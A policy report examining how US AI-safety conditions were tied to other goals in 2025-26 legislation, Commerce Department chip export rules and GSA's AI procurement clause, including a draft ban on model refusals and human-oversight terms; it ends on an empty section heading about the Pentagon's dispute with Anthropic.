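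Obernolte and Trahan went further on model safety in June with a discussion draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models, if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting dangerously without human oversight. Independent auditors would check whether each company follows its own plan, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

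Some industry groups accepted this trade. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council among the draft's supporters. The council led the campaign against the Chip Security Act, but it supported this draft even though it would place binding duties on some of the council's own members. The extra burden may have been small, because the duties appear to draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois that large developers already had to prepare for. Still, this is the clearest case so far of linkage making a model-safety condition acceptable to companies.

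The offer did much worse with the people it was meant to win over. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to overriding state laws. So did the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, who said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the three-year freeze in court to challenge other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

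Safety supporters could refuse a deal without losing much. On chip exports, many already wanted the controls and had little to trade. On state laws, companies want them to accept a freeze, and states can keep regulating if talks fail. Accepting a freeze in exchange for audits also carried risks for them. The freeze would take no new staff, but the audits would depend on a small Commerce Department office licensing enough competent auditors. The draft limited this risk by having the audit rules and the freeze expire together after three years, so Congress would have to pass another law to keep the freeze without the audits.

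Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, signed the letter. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a committee without opposition, but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. One local election can't show that voters rewarded him for the bill, but his support for AI rules evidently didn't stop Republicans from nominating him. The White House's opposition also raises doubts about whether Trump would sign a federal law with similar duties, though he may object less to one national rule than to a state's.

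### Where the talks stand

The June draft was so broad that up to eight House committees would have had jurisdiction over it, so its drafters split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The main safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a recombined package in December.

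The election changed the bargain before that could happen. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. If federal law required an audit every six months, for example, a state could keep a rule requiring one every three months, but not a rule requiring only one a year. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

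A floor would satisfy many of the draft's critics but deny companies most of what they hoped to gain, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said the goal was a consistent national standard and that preemption, the federal override of state laws, was not an end in itself. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He rejected a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

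These positions leave some room for a deal in which a single federal standard replaces state rules on catastrophic risk and leaves other AI rules to the states. Companies would probably accept stricter audits for such a deal than for a federal minimum that states could exceed. But Democrats will control both chambers from January, and many of them now see little reason to give up any state laws. They will still need at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature, and both will be harder to get for a bill that leaves state laws in place, since it would offer companies so little.

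## Conditions set by the Commerce Department without a vote

While Congress argued over these bills, BIS set conditions on AI exports by regulation. In January 2025 it published a rule covering almost the whole world, followed by one on chip sales to China in January 2026 and one on renting chips remotely in November 2026. The Trump administration abandoned the 2025 rule before companies had to comply. Both 2026 rules were in force at the start of December 2026.

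### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions listed in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Buyers in 18 countries, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, needed no licence. Many other countries had a cap, and BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached it. A buyer could also receive a small quantity each year without a licence. The White House estimated this allowance at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

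Companies planning large data centres could apply for a general authorisation if they accepted security terms. An American or allied company with a "universal" authorisation could build in most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with 100,000 chips could therefore place up to 25,000 outside the allied group but at most 7,000 in Malaysia, so it would need to build in at least four countries outside the group to use its full allowance.

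Companies based elsewhere could seek a "national" authorisation for particular sites. Applicants had to be able to verify that their chips were still in the approved country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named timed pings as one method, according to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three of its provisions (BIS, 2025).

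Another diversion condition in the rule restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private.

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. The European Commission also objected, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 favoured countries. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with countries it treated as second-tier. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. Companies would otherwise have had to comply from 15 May.

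### What an exporter must prove to sell the H200 to China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell H200-class chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. The January rule introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, if the exporter supplies certain evidence. The main requirements in BIS's text are below.

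| Term | What the exporter must supply | When officials can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales cap | Figures showing that China will receive no more than half as much computing power from the product as American customers have received | Before export |
| Domestic supply | Data showing that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users | Partly before export, because it depends on future orders |
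| Customer screening | The buyer's screening procedures, its physical security and a list of certain remote users | Mostly after export, in China |
| Model weights | A commitment that a buyer renting out computing power will not pass trained models to undisclosed users without permission | After export, in China |
| Independent testing | A laboratory certificate confirming the chip's technical specifications | Before export |

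The cap covers all shipments since American customers first received the product. Suppose Nvidia has sold 1 million H200s for use in the United States. It can then sell up to 500,000 to China in total. If American customers buy another 200,000, the limit rises to 600,000. But if they switch entirely to newer chips, the limit stops rising, even if Chinese demand keeps growing. A chip made only for the Chinese market would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

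If the January rule covered all of the nearly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers by May, Nvidia and AMD would have to sell about 1.76 million of the same products in the United States before they could ship all the approved chips.

As proof of domestic supply, an exporter must certify that selling H200s to China will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, so a backlog of newer Blackwell chips could block the sale. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", so a company that usually takes six months to deliver could argue that an American customer who waits six months has suffered no delay. It is also hard for an outsider to verify what a chip factory would have made without the Chinese order.

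Customer screening also covers remote users. The exporter must list intended cloud customers with links to China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The rule comes closest to regulating AI models when it requires buyers that rent out computing power to keep military and other barred users from remotely accessing any algorithm trained on the chips.

The testing laboratory must be based in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each shipment. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters using it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. Once experts agreed on what to test for, a model-safety condition could work the same way, requiring an independent tester's approval before a sale.

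### How the government collects its 25 percent

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The fee is not in BIS's rule. The government collects it through an import tariff, which Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 in the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

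An import tariff can raise money from exports because Nvidia has its H200s made in Taiwan. Case-by-case review is open only to chips exported from the United States, and the laboratory must test them there. Chips going straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, before they go to China. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules this out. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the tariff is charged on imports.

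The 25% tariff applies to a chip's value on import, so it may not equal 25% of the final sale price. In a hypothetical case, an H200 imported at $20,000 and sold in China for $30,000 would incur a $5,000 tariff, or about 17% of the sale price.

The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups and public agencies. But it applies to covered chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown. Trump justified the tariff by citing America's dependence on foreign chip production, and the main text of the proclamation does not mention China.

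Revenue is a separate goal from security, and the two can conflict. If an official refuses a licence because the buyer screens its customers poorly, the government loses the tariff on that sale. The tariff may help keep the White House in favour of the sales, but it gives nobody a reason to enforce the other conditions. It has probably raised little from China so far, since Eastland reports that Nvidia stopped selling the licensed H200s.

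### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In October 2023 BIS prohibited exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but it did not make clear whether the ban covered chips that a Chinese company would only rent.

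The Biden administration first tried to address cloud access in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to check the identities of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was closer to a model-safety condition than anything in the 2026 rules, because it depended partly on what a model might be able to do. But the administration left office without finishing the rule.

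In May 2025 the Trump administration issued guidance telling exporters that a data centre's plan to train models for Chinese companies on the exported chips was a warning sign. If the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, a foreign company that trained them could be put on the Entity List, which restricts what it can receive from the United States.

The November 2026 rule went further by requiring licences for data centres serving Chinese companies. The requirement applies once a data centre reaches the power of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS counts "linked" data centres together. If a Japanese provider rents 400 H200s to Chinese customers in each of two data centres, neither reaches the threshold alone, but they count as 800 if the provider runs them as one system. Separate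 sites with 400 chips each would be less useful for training one large model, so the rule concentrates on the clusters that matter most for such training.

Whether a supplier needs a licence can also depend on its customer's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier may need one if a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to disclose enough about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers that do not need a licence must still warn recipients that a later change of use could require one.

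Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those online shops use, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS is therefore willing to make the licence requirement depend on what an AI system does. It could in principle also exempt models that had passed a safety test, although someone would have to verify the results.

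The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients based in the United States are exempt but must send BIS monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This exemption should reduce opposition from American cloud companies, which can keep expanding in those countries while local competitors wait for licences. However, the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to American-owned data centres.

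### Chips for the Gulf states

The Gulf states want large numbers of American chips, and American officials worry that China could get access to them there. In 2024 BIS let data centres in the Middle East apply for "validated end user" status, which allowed them to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* describes the conditions. Applicants had to disclose current and potential customers, describe their cybersecurity measures, report to the American government and let its inspectors in. BIS could also limit the number of chips and ask the host government for assurances about their use.

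The Emirati AI company G42 shows how a buyer might be persuaded to change suppliers. G42 had worked with Huawei, but it agreed to use American technology as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft. A White House adviser welcomed the move away from Huawei. Getting Gulf companies to abandon Chinese equipment was thus a goal, along with protecting the chips.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not describe those requirements in detail, so outsiders could not judge whether they were as strict as those in the 2024 programme.

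A few large buyers with known sites are easier to inspect than hundreds of small resellers, and Gulf companies that want more American chips have a reason to keep their promises. But their demand also makes them valuable customers, so Washington could be reluctant to cut them off. The November 2026 rule abolished the validated data-centre programme and set a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals in which every party has advance approval. The security of the exempt sales now depends heavily on how BIS chooses the approved companies and whether it rechecks them.

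### Would conditions lead companies to build safer chips?

Burga, a fellow at the Washington research group Institute for Progress, argues that controls should be lighter for chips with better safeguards. A ban applies equally to chips with and without the ability to reveal their location, so a manufacturer gains no sales by adding the feature. If safer chips faced fewer restrictions, manufacturers would compete to develop them.

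His proposal would have changed the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers. In countries where smuggling was a concern, the annual limit per buyer would fall from 1,700 chips to 200, unless the chips had a new "High Security" certificate. Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so a certificate would allow up to $37.5 million in extra sales per buyer each year. To get one, a company would have to show that its chips could report their location or become less useful for training dangerous models if someone misused them, and that the safeguard was hard to remove.

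In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and the large American cloud providers now advertise services that meet the standard. This precedent offers some support for export conditions, but customers already wanted secure data, whereas the key-recovery condition of the 1990s gave them a product they trusted less. Few customers would ask for location checks, so the 2016 rule is a weaker precedent for those.

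Critics of the H200 rule see conditions as a way to justify sales that should not happen. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse the policy and write "durable guardrails" into law. Kessler argued in a BIS statement that selling H200s under "controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry.

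Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen without the condition. Burga's proposal would tighten the rules for ordinary chips and leave the old limit in place for safer ones. If someone defeated the safeguard, smugglers would be no better off than before. The H200 rule replaced a near-ban with conditional sales, so if its conditions fail, China will have chips it probably would not have received otherwise. Burga opposes using technical safeguards to justify exports to China or Russia, because a determined government could get around them.

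Enforcement is also harder after the sale. Representative Brian Mast argued at the hearing that private Chinese companies buy chips for uses that ultimately help the military. If he is right, confirming that a buyer is a private company does little to rule out military use. BIS promises to confirm exporters' statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", but checking who uses a data centre in China would probably need Chinese cooperation.

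BIS estimated that the H200 rule would add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly include the time needed to prove that a Chinese sale takes no factory capacity from American customers. According to Mayer Brown, the agency was due to receive at least $10 million more in fiscal year 2026 to enforce controls on advanced chips. The money should help with investigations, but it cannot give inspectors access to Chinese buildings.

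Because BIS has limited staff, Burga would make chip companies prove that their safeguards work, with technical help from the Defense Department and NIST. He also points out that an imperfect condition can still be useful. A smuggler can take a chip offline to hide its location, but BIS could use the missing reports to decide where to investigate. This is a good argument for location checks in countries where BIS can follow up, but a much weaker one for the H200 rule's promises about remote users and model weights, since nothing in the chip would reveal that a buyer had broken them.

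### How long the conditions lasted

BIS can impose a condition without a vote in Congress, but the same administration or a later one can remove it just as easily.

| Condition | Introduced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and reporting for validated data centres | 2024 | BIS abolished the programme in November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
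| Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own | September 2025 | BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 |
| H200 conditions | January 2026 | In force, but Nvidia stopped selling the chip to China |
| Remote-access rule | November 2026 | In force, with public comments open until January 2027 |

The Diffusion Rule shows how easily the Commerce Department can undo a condition. Kessler stopped enforcement by instructing his staff, though the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS had a replacement.

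Foreign governments can also gain influence over rules that a president is free to trade away. BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November (Edelman, 2025, *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities*). The suspension was part of a trade truce with China. If Congress had enacted the same restrictions without a waiver, Trump could not have offered to suspend them on his own.

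The remote-access rule also has a legal weakness. Congress had not passed the bill that would have given BIS authority over remote access, and WilmerHale finds it unclear whether existing law covers every part of the rule. BIS also now says that its 2023 wording already covered data centres where a Chinese company rented more than half of the capacity, and it advises companies that violated that wording to report themselves. Companies that relied on an earlier reading may be slower to trust BIS's next assurance.

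Short-lived rules are a particular problem for conditions meant to encourage new safeguards. Burga expects some of the features he wants to take years of research. Suppose a feature costs $100 million to develop and adds $40 million a year in profit because certified chips face fewer restrictions. The company would need two and a half years to recover its money. The Diffusion Rule lost its force after four months, and BIS had not adopted Burga's plan when it deleted the allowance he wanted to build on. A company that expects the same to happen again has little reason to start the research.

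## Safety terms in civilian government AI contracts

Rules on testing the government's own AI survived the change of president in 2025, but the AI Diffusion Rule did not. This may be because an agency that tests the AI it buys protects its own work.

The first draft of the government's main purchasing clause for AI required human oversight of the systems, but it also prohibited them from refusing requests because of their makers' policies.

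### Testing rules that survived a change of president

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely effects and test it in realistic conditions. While using the system, the agency had to monitor it and make sure that trained staff could step in. An agency that could not meet these requirements had to stop using the system or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer. That autumn, in a second memorandum, M-24-18, OMB told agencies to write contracts that would give them the information and access they needed from sellers to meet these requirements.

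The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025, with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 put the riskiest uses into a single category, "high-impact" AI. For these uses, agencies still had to test the AI beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. M-25-21 dropped specific duties to reduce discrimination between groups and to let people opt out of AI-based decisions where practicable.

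Congress may be partly responsible for this continuity. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 ordered OMB to issue guidance on agencies' AI. Congress passed the first as part of a spending bill and the second as part of a defence bill. Neither law lists the tests an agency must run, so the Trump administration could have weakened the tests much further than it did. But these duties fall on agencies, and a politician who opposes regulating AI companies can still want the government to check what it buys.

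The new administration's M-25-22 also made it policy to favour AI developed and produced in the United States. Mondaq reports that a July 2025 executive order barred agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and that OMB told agencies in December to revise their purchasing policies to match. The General Services Administration (GSA) was already using this language in August 2025, when it added products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its Multiple Award Schedule (also called the Federal Supply Schedule). In FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, a GSA official says the agency wants models that are truthful, accurate and free from ideological bias.

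A purchasing rule is easier to justify when it carries out a president's order. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), agencies must minimise purchasing regulations that have no basis in a law or executive order, are not essential to sound procurement, or do not fit the government-wide overhaul of purchasing rules. The "unbiased AI" rule carried out an executive order, but a new rule on dangerous abilities would need another justification.

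### Three versions of one clause

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, shortly after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", in the words of Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA had planned to put the clause into Schedule contracts that spring. It postponed this to give companies until 3 April to comment, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA released a second draft on 17 June and the final clause on 28 September.

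The March column below comes from GSA's own text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The other columns draw mainly on news reports and legal comparisons, including Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). "LLM" stands for large language model.

| Term | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI "capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except for LLMs in common products and incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and directly receives or produces government data |
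| Foreign components | Prohibits them | Contractors must "maximize" the use of American LLMs; incidental foreign parts are acceptable if they pose no security or control risk | Keeps the preference; rules on foreign control need not pass down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Refusals by the model | Prohibits refusals based on the company's "discretionary policies" | Removes the prohibition | No reported return of the prohibition |
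| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and work in the contract | No reported return of the broad licence |
| Human oversight | Means of oversight, intervention and tracing, with summaries of the system's steps | Still requires disclosure of intermediate steps | "Commercially reasonable" means, with summaries of recorded steps |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours for any confirmed or suspected security incident | Within 72 hours, including incidents at outside companies that handle government data | Within 72 hours if an incident affects the contract's LLM and may affect government data |
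| Subcontractors | The contractor answers for any outside AI provider | Duties depend on four supply-chain roles, each with its own clause | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

The clause used to cover AI systems but now covers only data in language models. It no longer applies to a fraud-detection or face-recognition system with no language model, though M-25-21 still requires the agency to test such a system if its use is high-impact.

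The September clause contains model-safety conditions, the clearest of which is human oversight. For example, if a system that reviews grant applications retrieves three documents from a database, it must let the agency see a summary of the steps it records. An official could then see that the system relied on an outdated document. MeriTalk notes that the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, so the official may not learn why the system relied on that document. The March draft would have required more, including links to the sources used and the reasons for sending a request to one model rather than another.

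Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can run automated tests of the model for safety, bias and truthfulness, but the clause does not require it to. The clause relies on memoranda such as M-25-21 to require testing. The March draft made this link explicit by requiring contractors to supply the information an agency needed for its impact assessment under that memorandum.

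The incident reporting requirements mainly cover data security. If an outsider steals government records through a chatbot, the contractor must report it within 72 hours. That deadline probably does not apply when a chatbot gives an official dangerous advice and no data is at risk.

### The draft that told AI systems not to refuse

The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose during the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's discretionary policies. The clause overrode the company's commercial terms, so the company could not have kept its restrictions by putting them in its terms of service.

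There are reasonable arguments for such a rule. Police investigating child abuse, or officials defending a network against malware, may need help that a consumer chatbot refuses to give. It is also uncomfortable in a democracy for a software company to decide which lawful things a government may do.

The law firm Ward & Berry objected on safety grounds. Its *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* argues that the ban could override guardrails developers build into their systems, that the term "discretionary policies" has no clear meaning, and that companies cannot easily separate out safeguards built in during training.

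A company can teach a model to refuse certain requests during training, or it can add instructions and filters around the finished model. Filters are relatively easy to switch off, while changing trained behaviour may mean retraining the model. The March draft explicitly did not require retraining or changes to the model's weights. So a company that had trained its model to refuse might have kept this safeguard, while an equally cautious company that used filters would have had to remove them.

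The civil-liberties objection is that an agency usually decides for itself whether its plans are "lawful", at least until somebody sues, and people may never learn that an AI system has profiled them. If a company forbids the use of its model to rank residents by their political views, the model's refusal can stop the first attempt. Under the March draft, the residents would have had to rely on a court, perhaps years later. Refusals can also stop an official's careless request or an intruder who has stolen an official's password.

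State and local police could have gained the same licence. The draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, and FedScoop reports that state and local governments can use the Schedule. A county police force buying a chatbot through the Schedule might have been able to insist that the company's limits on surveillance did not apply.

The draft could therefore have made AI systems less safe, even though it also required human oversight and warnings about weakened guardrails. An agency and a contractor could agree to change the licence and the ban on refusals for a particular order, but not the rules on oversight, American AI or political neutrality. A company that wanted to keep its safeguards would have had to negotiate for them with each agency separately.

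GSA removed the ban in June, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The June draft also limited the licence to the work described in each contract. Detailed accounts of the September clause in FedScoop, MeriTalk and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) don't say that GSA restored the ban. They could have left it out, but probably would have reported it, because a restored ban would have been among the most controversial terms in the clause.

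The government can still pressure companies whose models refuse too often. FedScoop reports that the June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor fixed performance problems, while the September clause lets it suspend a model "at any time". An agency could use this power to stop a dangerous system quickly, or to suspend one whose safeguards it found inconvenient. A company that feared suspension might loosen its safeguards without being asked.

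Companies had a commercial reason to resist the broad licence, because it would have limited their control over their own products. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower version (PSC 2026). This resembles Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", since the companies' interest in keeping control coincided with the public's interest in keeping safeguards. It is unclear whether the safety argument, the commercial one or something else persuaded GSA.

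### What companies objected to, and what they got

Many contractors neither build nor run the models they use. A consulting company may pay OpenAI or Google for access to a model and build a government service on top of it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that such a company cannot guarantee the model's neutrality, stop the model provider's staff from reviewing content or make the provider disclose the model's intermediate steps. Under the June draft, the company would have had to certify within 30 days of winning a contract whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign law. The coalition says model providers typically do not share this information.

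Compliance costs would burden small contractors most, a concern that GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) raised about the March draft. If compliance took a hypothetical $200,000 of legal and engineering work regardless of a contract's size, that would be 1% of a $20 million contract but 20% of a $1 million one. The coalition also expected contracting officers to add the clause as a precaution to broad contracts that might never involve AI. Small companies could then face the cost for work that had little to do with language models.

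These are good arguments for giving each duty to the company that can carry it out, but weaker ones for removing the duty, because somebody still has to be responsible for the system. They also have little force when the seller built the model, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did with their products on the Schedule.

Companies disagreed about who should carry the duties, and each side's proposal would have moved work away from its own companies. In its comments, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association for business software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers. Nvidia, which publishes open models, told GSA that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop.

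The September clause largely follows Nvidia's approach, passing duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the June draft's duties reached developers and operators who might have no part in the main contract. The September limit makes sense for protecting data, but it is a poor way to reach the people who decide how a model behaves. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never handles the government's data, so the clause gives it no duties. The contractor remains responsible but may have little power to make the model safer.

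Other objections also changed the text:

- Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, warned that the June draft could cover contractors' internal use of other companies' models. The September clause generally excludes internal tools that the government neither receives nor uses.
- The coalition feared that the government would own any output based on a contractor's existing material. The September clause says that contractors keep their existing products and technology.
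- Several commenters disliked the "unbiased AI principles". GSA replaced them with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.
- The June draft could have made a contractor pay the reasonable cost of removing a system after GSA ended its contract for cause. The September clause caps this at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on an order worth $2 million.

GSA rejected some requests. The clause still overrides companies' commercial terms, which Mondaq expects to remain a source of complaints. The Professional Services Council had asked for a phased start, but GSA set the effective date only three weeks after the final text and let contracting officers use the clause even sooner. However, Koses says GSA must offer "appropriate consideration" (something of value in return) to add the clause to an existing contract.

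Negotiators cut back both the safety requirements and the goals linked to them, whereas the usual fear about linkage is that they will keep the linked goal and discard the safety requirement. In March, the terms required contractors to use only American AI and barred their systems from favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GSA dropped the example in June and the rest of the "dogmas" rule in September. It kept the duty to be accurate and to admit uncertainty, so the part of the "unbiased AI" rule most useful for safety outlasted the partisan part. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", so companies cannot ignore the president's goal.

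The American-only rule and the neutrality rule probably did not help the safety terms win consent, because the companies whose agreement GSA needed objected to both. The two rules may have made the clause more attractive to the White House, but sellers would probably have accepted a clause covering only oversight and data security more readily.

### European contract clauses without the American partner goals

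European experience can help show which of these features come from Washington's politics. In March 2025 the European Commission's network for public buyers published updated model clauses for AI contracts. The clauses began as contract terms that the city of Amsterdam developed for algorithms. A full version covers high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who receives public benefits, and a lighter version covers other systems.

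Under the full version, the supplier must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The supplier must also make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack. These duties follow the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which also applies to private customers.

Human oversight and record-keeping appear in both the American and European terms, which suggests that public buyers want them whatever their politics. The European clauses contain no equivalent of America's ban on refusals, its preference for domestic AI or its rule against "ideological dogmas". They mainly pair safety with protecting fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination, which the Trump administration removed from its own minimum practices. Both America and Europe link safety to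 wider government goals, but the choice of goals depends on who is in power.

The European clauses have a different weakness, because public bodies can choose whether to use them. A city in a hurry, or one whose preferred supplier refuses the terms, can leave them out. GSA's contracting officers must use its clause whenever a purchase meets the conditions. But the AI Act stays in force if a European city omits the clauses, while GSA can rescind its clause without a vote in Congress.

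### How far a clause reaches beyond government customers

GSA's clause could reach buyers other than GSA. Alston & Bird reports that the agency intended it for contracts used across the government, including the Schedule. State and local governments that buy through the Schedule may benefit from oversight features they could not have negotiated alone.

The effect on private customers depends on whether a company changes its main product or makes a special version for the government. Making a special version is easier for an AI company than it was for the encryption companies of the 1990s, because an AI company can run the same model with different filters, instructions and record-keeping for each customer. The September clause calls for oversight suited to "the contracted use case", so a company can meet it without giving hospitals or banks the same controls.

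Some features will probably spread to other customers anyway. Once a company can give federal officials a record of its system's steps, it costs little to offer the same record to a bank that has to satisfy its own regulator. Changes to the model itself would spread further, since most companies would rather not train a separate model for the government, but the clause requires few such changes. The closest is the duty to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to be accurate and objective, and other users would also notice the effects.

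Because the March draft did not require retraining, companies could also have complied with its ban on refusals by switching off filters for agencies and leaving them on for everyone else. The public would have faced more danger from agencies' use of unfiltered chatbots than from weaker filters on consumer ones.

Information about risks is also unlikely to reach people outside the government. Contractors report weakened guardrails to the government, but the clause does not appear to require them to tell other customers. The March draft treated the government's tests as government data and did not require the government to disclose them. If an agency found that a popular model gave dangerous answers, it could have suspended the model for its own staff while the public went on using it. A requirement to publish serious test failures would help private customers more than most of the terms that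 GSA and the companies spent six months negotiating, although it would also help attackers find weaknesses.

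## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and limits on military AI

GSA dropped its ban on refusals by civilian AI systems within about three months. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, kept a similar demand. In early 2026 it broke with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, after the company insisted on keeping two limits on military use that the department refused to accept. But in June a Republican-controlled Senate committee approved limits on some of the same uses.

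### From contract talks to a ban

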